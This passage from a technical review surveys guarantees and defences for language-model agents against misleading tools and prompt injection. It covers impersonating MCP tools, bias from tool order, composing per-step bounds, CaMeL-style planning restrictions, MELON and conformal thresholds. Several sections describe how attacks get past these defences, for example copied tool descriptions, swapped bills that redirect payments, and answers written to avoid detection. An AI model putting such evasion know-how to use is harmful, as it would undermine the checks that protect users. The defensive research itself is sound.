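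Of the six kinds of misleading tool, only those with exaggerated claims often deceived the larger commercial models. On average, these models chose such a tool in about 22% of the runs that included one, compared with 3% or less for most of the other kinds. LLMCert-T's generator relies on similar claims. Planting all six kinds at once usually made the commercial models less likely to choose a misleading tool, whereas LLMCert-T's bounds fell as the number of added tools rose. The difference may arise because LLMCert-T's added tools all imitate the selector's last choice, while the planted tools differ from one another in ways that a careful reader can notice.

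Anand and Chattaraj tested every model with the same fixed set of planted tools. A low rate in their test is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who studies that particular agent.

Newer models also fail when a rival tool copies the right one. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) had five models choose between two tools that fetch a dataset, one from a trusted provider and one from an attacker. The tools used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an application combine tools from independent servers. In one test, the attacker's tool copied the trusted tool's name and description and accepted the same inputs. In another, it had an unrelated name but a description that claimed official approval. The figures for the second test are averages over five such names.

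| Model | Chose the exact copy | Asked the user instead | Chose the "approved" tool | Asked the user instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 16% | 46% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 22% |

No model chose the attacker's tool when its name and description were unrelated and its inputs were incompatible. Copying the name and description made no difference while the inputs stayed incompatible. When the inputs were also made compatible, models chose the attacker's tool 78% of the time on average.

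Each cell for the exact copy comes from 50 trials. If these were independent, choosing the copy in all 50 would give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the chance of choosing the trusted tool. But the trials used ten wordings of one request, five times each. Counting each wording once, and treating the ten as a random sample, raises the bound to about 26%.

An agent cannot distinguish a tool from its exact copy by reasoning better about their descriptions, because the descriptions are identical. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which provider to use, which is sensible when someone is there to answer. Asking would count as a failure under LLMCert-T's rule, which requires a right choice in every round. Anbiaee and colleagues argue that the software should tie each tool to a verified provider, so that the choice no longer depends on text an attacker can copy.

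If a model consistently prefers one of two identical tools, their descriptions can't explain the preference, and their order in the list is one likely cause. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five recent models pairs of tools that could do the same job. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, every model chose the one listed first in 92% to 100% of trials. An evaluator who always lists the added tools last could therefore certify a much higher success rate than the agent would achieve under attack, so the trials have to vary the list order.

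A clear difference in function can outweigh the order of the tools. When a user asked to send a copy of an email to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose it in every valid trial, even when it came second. But renaming that tool's "to" field to "recipient_id" cut its share to between 53% and 67% for three of the models, although it was still the only tool that could do the job.

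## From one certified decision to a whole agent run

Most of the certificates described so far cover one decision, such as a label, an answer or the choice of a tool. LLMCert-T's trials last up to ten rounds, but each round repeats the same choice. An agent booking a room may make 50 different decisions, and the user cares about the result of the whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of observations and actions in one run.

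### Combining step guarantees

If each of T steps succeeds with probability at least p, whatever happened earlier in the run, then all T steps succeed with probability at least p^T. This bound may not hold if each step's success probability is at least p overall but not after every possible history. In that case, the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities, still guarantees that all T steps succeed with probability at least 1 − T(1 − p).

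| Success per step | Steps | Product rule | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The product rule fails when p is only an average over histories. Suppose a run has ten steps and uses one of ten booking sites, chosen at random. The first step always fails on the first site, the second step on the second site, and so on. Each step succeeds in 90% of runs, so the product rule gives a 35% success rate for whole runs. But every run fails, because each site makes one of the steps fail. The union bound correctly gives zero. If all ten steps failed on the same site instead, 90% of runs would succeed, with the same success rate for each step.

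Certified accuracy is an average of this kind. It is the share of test questions that a system is certified to answer correctly under the worst-case distractors. RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 71% on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't mean that an agent would answer ten such questions in a row correctly with probability at least 0.71^10, because every run might include questions that the system gets wrong.

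*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) defines p as the lowest success probability over all safe states and all inputs the attacker may send, which makes the product rule valid against any attacker strategy. But an evaluator who samples histories can only estimate the average success probability and cannot determine the lowest, however many samples they take.

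When steps tend to fail together, an evaluator can tighten the union bound. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) links pairs of steps without forming a loop, then subtracts from the union bound the probability that both steps fail, for each linked pair. Suppose each of 50 steps fails 1% of the time, and each neighbouring pair fails together 0.5% of the time. Linking the neighbouring pairs lowers the bound on run failure from 0.50 to 0.50 − 49 × 0.005, or about 0.26.

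Subtracting every pair, linked or not, could understate the risk. With three or more steps, knowing how every pair behaves is not enough to determine the exact risk. For example, if three steps each fail half the time and every pair is independent, the chance that all three succeed can be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

Guarantees for single steps carry over to the whole run without loss only when p is exactly 1. *ToolGate* (2026) proves the safety of whole runs in this way. If the starting state satisfies a rule, such as a spending limit, and every permitted tool call preserves that rule, the rule holds after any number of calls.

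### When the attacker can react

The union bound also fails if the evaluator measures the steps under the wrong conditions. Suppose the second step fails only after the agent has opened one particular venue's page, which happens in 1% of clean runs, so the step's measured success rate is 99%. An attacker then writes a search listing that leads the agent to open that page every time. Opening it is a reasonable choice, so the first step counts as correct, but the second step now always fails.

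Later distractors can also depend on what the agent has done. A website's owner can see which pages the agent opens and what it types into a form, and can choose the next page accordingly. An early mistake may give the attacker more chances, for example if the agent signs up for a mailing list and then has to read the messages.

Checking steps separately can miss a bad run even if every check is right. As *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) points out, actions that each look plausible can combine into an unsafe outcome. Reading a guest list and emailing a caterer are both normal parts of planning an event, but together they can leak the guests' details.

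On the other hand, both formulas count any mistake as a failed run, although an agent that opens the wrong page can often go back. They can therefore greatly underestimate how often agents that recover well succeed.

### Certifying the total score of a game

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error to maximise a score, faced these problems before language agents were common. A policy is the rule that chooses an action from each observation. Earlier certificates showed that an attacker could not change the policy's action at a given step, but one uncertified step could leave no useful guarantee on the total score.

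Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total score directly. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation, and the policy acts on that single noisy copy. The attacker may also change every observation, as long as the total change over the whole game, measured in the same way as for images, is no larger than B. If the policy reaches a given score with probability p when there is noise but no attack, then under attack it reaches that score with probability at least

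Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

For p = 0.95, this is about 0.87 when B is half of σ and 0.74 when B equals σ. The formula does not depend on the number of steps, and some actions may change under attack as long as the final score stays high enough.

The formula looks like the one for images, but the proof for images doesn't cover an attacker who reacts to the policy's actions. In a game, the policy's first action can reveal information about the noise in the first observation. The attacker can use this to choose how to change the second observation, so the attacked observations no longer follow a simple shifted bell curve.

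Kumar and colleagues solve this by first showing that an attacker gains nothing from acting at random. They then show that no reactive attacker can lower the guarantee more than one who spends the whole budget B on the first observation. This works because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the size of a change affects the worst case.

The experiments covered four simple games and used 10,000 noisy games for each certificate. In Cartpole (a balancing task) and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the certified average score against any attack within the budget was higher than the score of an undefended policy under an actual attack. The method produced no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which runs until one side scores 21 goals.

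Full Pong is almost a series of separate rounds, so a small change in one round has little effect on the rest. But the proof has to allow for a game in which one change ruins everything that follows. A single certificate for an agent that handles 20 unrelated errands in one session would be too pessimistic for the same reason, and a separate certificate for each errand would give better guarantees.

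A later paper, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), uses optimisation to bound the average total score directly.

### Radii, percentiles and a search tree

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents three certificates for policies that estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest value. The attacker can change every observation by up to ε, so the total possible change grows with the number of steps.

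The first certificate gives a radius for each action, computed from the gap between the two highest values after averaging over noisy copies. In Pong, these radii rose and fell in a regular pattern as the ball moved back and forth. If the game always responds to an action in the same way, an attacker cannot change a run as long as ε is smaller than the smallest radius along it.

The second certificate covers the total score. Over H steps, the changes can add up to ε√H. The certificate guarantees that the median score under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the scores without an attack. If σ is ten times ε, this is the 16th percentile for a game of 100 steps, but only the 2nd percentile for 400 steps.

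The third certificate allows some actions to change. At each step, the program lists every action an attacker could cause, follows each one and records the worst final score. If a run has only three uncertain decisions, each with two possible actions, and the new branches add no others, there are at most eight runs to follow. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, there would be about 10^15 runs, unless many of them led back to the same states. A language agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, because its input includes the transcript of everything it has done.

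### Which assumptions fail for language agents

Several conditions that hold in these games do not hold for an agent on the web.

| Assumption in the game certificates | Language agent |
|---|---|
| The attacker changes only what the agent observes | The attacker may also control what happens, for example by supplying a tool that takes a payment |
| The changes stay within a fixed limit | Each new page can add more of the attacker's text, and a misled agent may open more pages |
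| Each observation is a list of numbers with a fixed length | Inserted text can have any length and has no natural size |
| The same action always has the same result (needed for the tree search) | Prices, search results and the model's own wording vary |
| The agent has a short list of actions (needed for the tree search) | A tool call can contain free text |
| The game reports the score | A judge has to decide whether the run succeeded |

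Certifying the whole run carries over to token deletion. Suppose software deletes each token of untrusted text with probability q when the text arrives, and the agent sees only what remains. The earlier insertion bound then applies to the whole run. If the agent completes a share μ of clean runs with deletion, and an attacker inserts at most r tokens in total, the agent completes at least a share q^r · μ of runs under attack, even if the attacker watches each action before choosing the next token.

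The software has to decide at random whether to delete each token only once, and then keep that decision. If it decided again every time the agent reread its transcript, an inserted token would get a new chance to appear at every step. Kumar and colleagues take the same precaution in their games by fixing the noise on each frame when it first arrives.

As with single decisions, this bound is too weak for ordinary distractors. Even at a deletion rate of 90%, where the agent receives only a tenth of each page, a 130-token paragraph reduces the guaranteed share to about one in a million.

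### Smoothing messages between agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a mistake can spread. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to a simple version of this problem. Each agent holds a number between 0 and 1 and updates it after reading its neighbours' numbers, and the group tries to agree on one value.

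Their method works at two levels:

1. An agent questions each neighbour several times with slightly altered inputs, and combines the replies into one report.
2. It then makes its own decision several times, adding noise to the reports and to its own number. It discards the most extreme results and averages the rest.

In the main test, ten agents running GPT-3.5 formed a ring, and some of them sent false numbers. On average, the honest agents ended up 0.125 away from where they would have been without the false numbers. Smoothing cut this to 0.013. Hu and colleagues also simulated ten drones flying in formation and found that smoothing kept the formation close to its normal shape. They report no certified radii for either test.

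The theorem establishes a radius for a single decision, using the same argument as Cohen and colleagues. It divides the possible outputs into regions and shows that the most common region stays the same if the neighbours' numbers change by less than the radius. But the system outputs an average, not the most common region. If 60% of the results are near 0.2 and 40% are near 0.9, the most common region is around 0.2, while the average is close to 0.5.

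The claims about the whole network have no full proof. One is that an error shrinks each time it passes through an agent, by a factor of about 1 − Φ(r/σ), where r is that agent's certified radius. This factor is one half when the radius is zero, so the formula implies that even an agent with no guarantee halves every error. Another claim is that the tolerable share of malicious agents is proportional to the smallest radius, but no constant is given, so nobody can calculate the share.

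The results therefore show a measured improvement in behaviour but do not prove a bound for a network of agents. Asking a neighbour the same question repeatedly can expose inconsistent answers, but a malicious agent can tell the same lie every time. The method also adds noise to numbers, so agents that exchange sentences would need a different kind of noise and a new proof.

### A bound on accumulated distortion

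Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, ask whether small errors compound over a chain of tool calls. They give each response a distortion score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of missing or wrong facts with the embedding distance between the response and the correct facts. They then bound D(T), the sum of these scores over T steps.

The average of D(T) can grow at most in proportion to T, but this follows from the definition, since T numbers that are each at most 1 cannot add up to more than T. It would be true of any agent, however badly its errors snowballed. The theorem's real content concerns how far a single run can stray above the average. With probability at least 1 − η, the excess is less than

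(1 + C) · √(2T ln(1/η)), where C = α/(1 − βB)

B is the largest number of later queries that one response can directly influence, β sets how quickly that influence fades, and α sets its initial strength. The proof tracks the expected final total, updated as each response arrives. This forecast is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value. If no single response can move the forecast by more than 1 + C, a standard inequality limits how far it can move over the whole run.

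The proof requires βB to be less than 1, so that the effect of each response fades geometrically. In the experiments, β is 0.7 and B is 1. If α is 1, the margin for ten steps at 95% confidence is about 34, even though the total distortion cannot exceed 10. At the measured average of about 0.5 per step, the theorem would give no useful bound for runs shorter than about 450 steps.

The plotted limits look much tighter because Fan and colleagues replace the theorem's constant of 17.8 with 0.096, which they justify by the geometric pattern of influence. This change doesn't explain all of the difference. For Mistral-7B, whose first step had an average distortion of 0.44, their stated formula gives a limit of about 12.5 after ten steps, but they report 8.83.

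The experiments also build in the assumption they are meant to test, because the program makes each new query depend on earlier ones with probability β. The tools return stored answers that never vary. In a real booking, the effect of an early mistake might not fade. If the agent picks the wrong venue at step 3, every later step may involve that venue, and a payment at step 10 may be final.

An agent can also fail its task with low distortion. The score compares each response with the correct facts for that step's query, so an agent that has been led to the wrong venue can report that venue's prices perfectly and score close to zero. When Fan and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the tool outputs for Mistral-7B, the total distortion over 30 steps rose only from 15.89 to 15.96. They interpret this as robustness, but the score may be insensitive to corrupted information.

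Their finding that "semantic weighting" cuts distortion by about 80% has a similar explanation. The weighting changes how distortion is scored, giving less weight to exact facts and more to general similarity, but leaves the agent unchanged. Booking a room needs the opposite weighting, because one wrong digit matters. Fan and colleagues therefore advise against heavy paraphrasing in their published summary when a task requires exactness. Their advice to check the agent's information against a trusted source about every nine steps is sensible, but the nine comes from the assumed value of β.

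### Certifying each step or the whole run

An evaluator can avoid combining steps by using a statistical certificate that counts each complete run as one success or failure. The steps within a run can then depend on one another in any way, and the distractors can react to the agent according to a declared rule.

Testing whole runs also takes far fewer decisions than certifying each step separately. Suppose the goal is to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of runs succeed. The evaluator needs 59 complete runs without a failure, or 2,950 decisions if each run has 50 steps. To reach the same conclusion from separate step certificates and the union bound, the evaluator must show, with 99.9% confidence for each step, that the step fails at most 0.1% of the time. That takes about 6,900 trials per step without a failure, or about 345,000 decisions in total.

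The evaluator could instead test one randomly chosen step from each of about 3,000 fresh runs, which bounds the average failure rate over all steps. But reaching a late step means running most of the trajectory, and by then it is usually simpler to finish the run and record the result.

| | Separate step certificates | Whole-run certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needed in the example | About 345,000 | 2,950 |
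| What a failure reveals | Which step failed | Only that the run failed, unless someone reads the log |
| Mistakes that the agent corrects | Count as failures | Don't matter if the result is right |
| After a change to one component | Repeat the affected steps | Repeat all the runs |
| Longer runs | Recalculate if the new steps have certificates | Run new trials |

Step certificates are easier to maintain, but a change elsewhere in the agent can still invalidate some of them. If a developer replaces the search tool, the booking step may receive different pages, and an average measured on the old pages would no longer apply. A guarantee that covers every input in a stated set would still hold if the new inputs stay within that set.

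In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) show how an evaluator can reuse some measurements when part of an agent changes. They draw the agent as a graph, where points are components and arrows are the information passed between them. Each arrow gets a number for how much successful attack could pass through it, regardless of what comes after. Suppose an attacked image makes a captioning model write a misleading caption 80% of the time, and the main model follows half of those captions. The first arrow gets 0.8 and the second gets 0.4. If the developer replaces the main model, only the second number has to be measured again.

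In tests on simulated shopping, forum and classified-advert sites, adding a component that reviewed the agent's work cut attack success by a relative 23% when the attacker did not target the reviewer. When the attacker also targeted the added components, these more elaborate agents were 15% to 20% easier to hijack than the simpler ones. These figures come from particular attacks, so they help find weak components but are not guarantees.

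A developer can combine the two approaches by certifying whole runs and keeping the logs to see where failures begin. Step certificates are most useful when only a few decisions matter. For example, a requirement might depend on only three decisions, such as the venue, the date and the payment. If each is right with probability at least 0.99 whatever happened before, the product rule guarantees that all three are right with probability at least 0.97, even if the run has 50 steps.

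## Guarantees about permitted actions instead of correct answers

A developer can guarantee that an agent will take only permitted actions, even without proving that its answers are correct. For example, the software that carries out tool calls can enforce a spending limit. Several recent systems restrict everything an agent does in this way. Their guarantees hold for distractors of any length, but a permitted action may still be wrong.

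### How CaMeL restricts an agent

The best-known example is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the model that plans the work away from any text that might mislead it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the procedure:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
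2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a web page or an email, it passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

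For the room booking, the program might look like this:

```
pages = search_rooms("Thursday afternoon", people=8)
choice = extract("cheapest room under £200, with start time", pages)
book_room(choice.room, choice.time)
```

Suppose one of the pages contains an instruction to email the guest list to a stranger. The planning model never reads the page and the program has no email step, so the agent cannot send the email. The page can still change the value of `choice`, so CaMeL also needs policies. For example, a policy could block any venue that isn't on an approved list.

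*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines the guarantee to mean that the tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on trusted information, and that every call satisfies the policy. Untrusted text can influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it cannot add a new one.

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so a long run can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before any tool runs. It can verify that no path through the program pays a venue before someone approves it, or that a confirmation follows every deposit. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. These rules can require a booking call, but they don't ensure that the call contains the right room and time.

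### Wrong choices that the rules allow

Last year's conference programme lists rooms and times but contains no instructions. If the second model takes the start time from it, the program may book the right room for 9.30 in the morning. The plan is unchanged and the venue is approved, so CaMeL's guarantee holds, but the user has no room on Thursday afternoon.

A policy could require an afternoon start, but it would still allow a one o'clock booking when the correct time was three. To exclude every mistake, someone would have to write the correct answer into the policy for each request. An agent could satisfy the guarantee and book the wrong time on every request, so the guarantee gives no lower bound on accuracy under distraction.

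Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) acknowledge this limit in *CapLite*. Their system commits to every call that changes something, such as a payment or a booking, before the agent reads any tool results. It then allows the call only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and object, or the user confirms the missing ones. Injected text can still change dates, times and the final answer. In the room-booking example, CapLite would ask the user to confirm the room, because the request doesn't name one, but it would not check the time.

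Some harmful actions also look exactly like the requested ones. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested an agent on requests that included reading a bill from a file and paying it. An attacker who replaces the bill can redirect the payment, and a system that tracks only where data came from cannot distinguish the two bills. It can block the attack only by refusing to pay any bill read from a file. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on this task.

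### Conditions outside the model

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a security guarantee requires an explicit policy, a clear definition of the trusted components, and a check on every route by which the agent can act. In one case it describes, developers had restricted agents' direct internet connections, but a package service could still make unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf.

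The labels also have to be correct. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labelled public even when a secret determined whether the program changed it. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so repeated failures can leak information.

To avoid such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof of a property called noninterference. Under this property, changing untrusted data cannot change the probability of any trusted output, except by affecting whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no comparable proof. The new language lets a plan explicitly accept untrusted data as trusted, which weakens the guarantee for that data. Both successful bill attacks depended on this exception.

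Guarantees for single agents don't automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its instructions to another, which treated the text as trusted and emailed private data to an attacker. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent ran CaMeL. None succeeded when the agents had to pass untrusted values through a separate channel that the planning models could not read.

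### What the restrictions cost

The table shows how many tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL when not under attack. All the tests use AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. The first row comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), which took the CaMeL figure from published results. The other rows come from Xu and colleagues and from Garby and colleagues.

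| Tasks and models | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| All tasks, 15 open models, mostly small | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% (CaMeL with policies off) | 37.5% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) each report that CaMeL completed about 30% of the tasks.

Part of the loss in task success comes from planning in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss by running CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. Task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent could not add a step after seeing an unexpected result.

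The banking row shows how much the policies reduce task completion, separately from the effect of planning in advance. The size of this drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times, but it was similar for a second model. Better models can write better programs, which should reduce the number of tasks that fail because of planning in advance, but they still cannot complete a task that requires a data flow the policy forbids.

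### Limiting the rate of wrong arguments

A developer who finds fixed rules too restrictive can instead accept a small, stated rate of errors. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the arguments of tool calls, such as a recipient or an amount. The system scores how much untrusted text seems to have influenced each argument by taking the argument's similarity to that text and subtracting its similarity to the user's request. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system restores a trusted value or stops the call.

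A method called conformal risk control sets the threshold:

1. Collect n arguments from clean and attacked runs, and label as a violation each one that untrusted text changed against the user's intent.
2. For each possible threshold, count the violations k that it would let through.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the acceptable rate.

If new arguments come from the same source as the calibration data, on average at most a fraction α of them will be violations that get through. With 499 calibration arguments and α = 1%, the threshold may let through up to four of the violations among them. With fewer than 99 calibration arguments, no threshold can support a 1% limit, even one that lets no violations through.

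A limit on the violation rate across all arguments can hide failures in the few that matter most. In the test data, about 12% of arguments were targets, meaning values such as recipients and accounts. Among 1,000 arguments, a 1% limit allows ten violations, and all ten could fall among the 120 targets, a rate of about 8%. In one experiment with an overall limit of 10%, the measured violation rate was 2.9%, but every attack on a target succeeded.

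Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of argument. Across six models, the share of attacked runs in which a high-risk argument got through fell from 39.7% without a defence to 6.0% with a single overall threshold and to zero with separate thresholds. But the system also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments. Task success fell from 35.1% to 25.2% when the system restored trusted values, and to 9.9% when it stopped the calls. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so the agents had no chance to recover.

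Some types of argument are too rare to have their own threshold. No calibration set had more than 22 credentials, such as passwords, so Rahman and colleagues grouped credentials with other high-risk arguments. A 1% limit on the group doesn't guarantee a 1% limit on credentials, for the same reason that an overall limit doesn't protect targets.

An attacker can also make later use differ from the calibration data, for example by attacking more often. If attackers changed 10% of the recipients in the calibration data and a tenth of those changes got through, the violation rate would be 1%. If attackers then changed every recipient, the rate would rise to 10%. Calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem, but new kinds of attack could still raise the violation rate.

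Rahman and colleagues prove that the expected rate is at most α + TV for new kinds of attack. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new distributions. With α = 1% and TV = 0.2, the limit rises to 21%. An attacker who uses only attacks that the score misses can push the actual rate towards 100%.

The thresholds for each type stayed within a 2% limit in eight tests with new attacks or models, but Rahman and colleagues treat this as an experimental result rather than a certificate. In a harder test, attackers did not leave the harmful value word for word in the text. A single threshold set on the old attacks then allowed violations on 4.8% of targets on average and 60% in the worst case. Separate thresholds recalibrated on the new attacks kept the average below 0.1%, but with the weakest score they blocked or changed 84% of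 harmless arguments. Recalibration also needs labelled examples of the new attack, which a developer may not have until someone has used it.

Even when its assumptions hold, this guarantee doesn't cover ordinary distraction. An argument counts as a violation only if an attack changed it, so a start time copied from last year's programme would not count. The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of tool, missing steps or the order of calls.

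### What MELON proves

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks by running each step of an agent twice. The second run keeps the tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt, such as one to summarise the text and follow any instructions in it. If a tool call in the original run resembles one from the neutral runs, it probably came from the tool results rather than the user's request, so the system stops the agent.

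The paper's title calls this defence provable, but the proof covers an extended version that averages similarity scores over n neutral prompts. Suppose an attack has an expected score of μ, which is above the detection threshold θ. If the scores are independent, the chance of missing the attack is at most

exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and 100 prompts, this bound is about 0.00034, although the paper gives 0.00018. A similar bound limits false alarms.

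The proof assumes that attacks score above the threshold on average, which a developer would need to establish. If a new attack has an expected score of 0.3, then by the same inequality the system will almost certainly miss it, and extra prompts make a miss more likely. The main experiments used only one neutral prompt, and with the values above, the bound for one prompt allows a 92% chance of missing an attack.

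In those experiments, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 51% to 1%, but the share of user tasks completed under that attack also fell, from 54% to 33%. Of 66 attacks that got past MELON across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written answer instead of a tool call. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) reports newer tests in which at least one attack got past MELON in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set.

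MELON would also fail to detect the booking made for the wrong time. The conference programme contains no instruction to book anything, so the neutral run would probably make no booking call for MELON to match.

### How the designs compare

Xu and colleagues ran five defences on the same 15 open models. The defences differ in how much their security depends on what the agent's own model writes.

| Defence | What the model writes | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed | Tokens per run |
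|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | A list of permissions | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of tool calls | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and a checklist | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | A plan, with permissions set by fixed rules | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

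When the model decides what to allow, as in Progent, its mistakes let attacks through. Attacks succeeded against Progent on 14 of the 15 models. Mistakes in a CaMeL program usually make the task fail instead, and for one model 68% of the programs failed to run.

SPILLWAY checks whether the user named the recipient or account, or whether a trusted tool returned it in a structured field, such as an email's sender. It does not use a fixed plan. In Lim and colleagues' tests on three models, no standard attack succeeded, and SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack on average than the other defences they tested. Its guarantee covers only where an action goes, so it does not rule out sending misleading content to the right person.

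These comparisons may overstate how well systems with fixed plans perform. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue that agents often have to change their plans when a tool fails or returns something unexpected, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. They propose letting models judge changes to a plan from short, structured summaries instead of raw web pages, and asking the user when the request is ambiguous.

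AgentDojo's attacks are also too weak to show what a guarantee adds. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter in which a language model removes suspicious text from tool results. With GPT-4o, the filter stopped every AgentDojo attack, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.6% for CaMeL. The filter has no guarantee, and an attacker who studies it may find wording that gets through.
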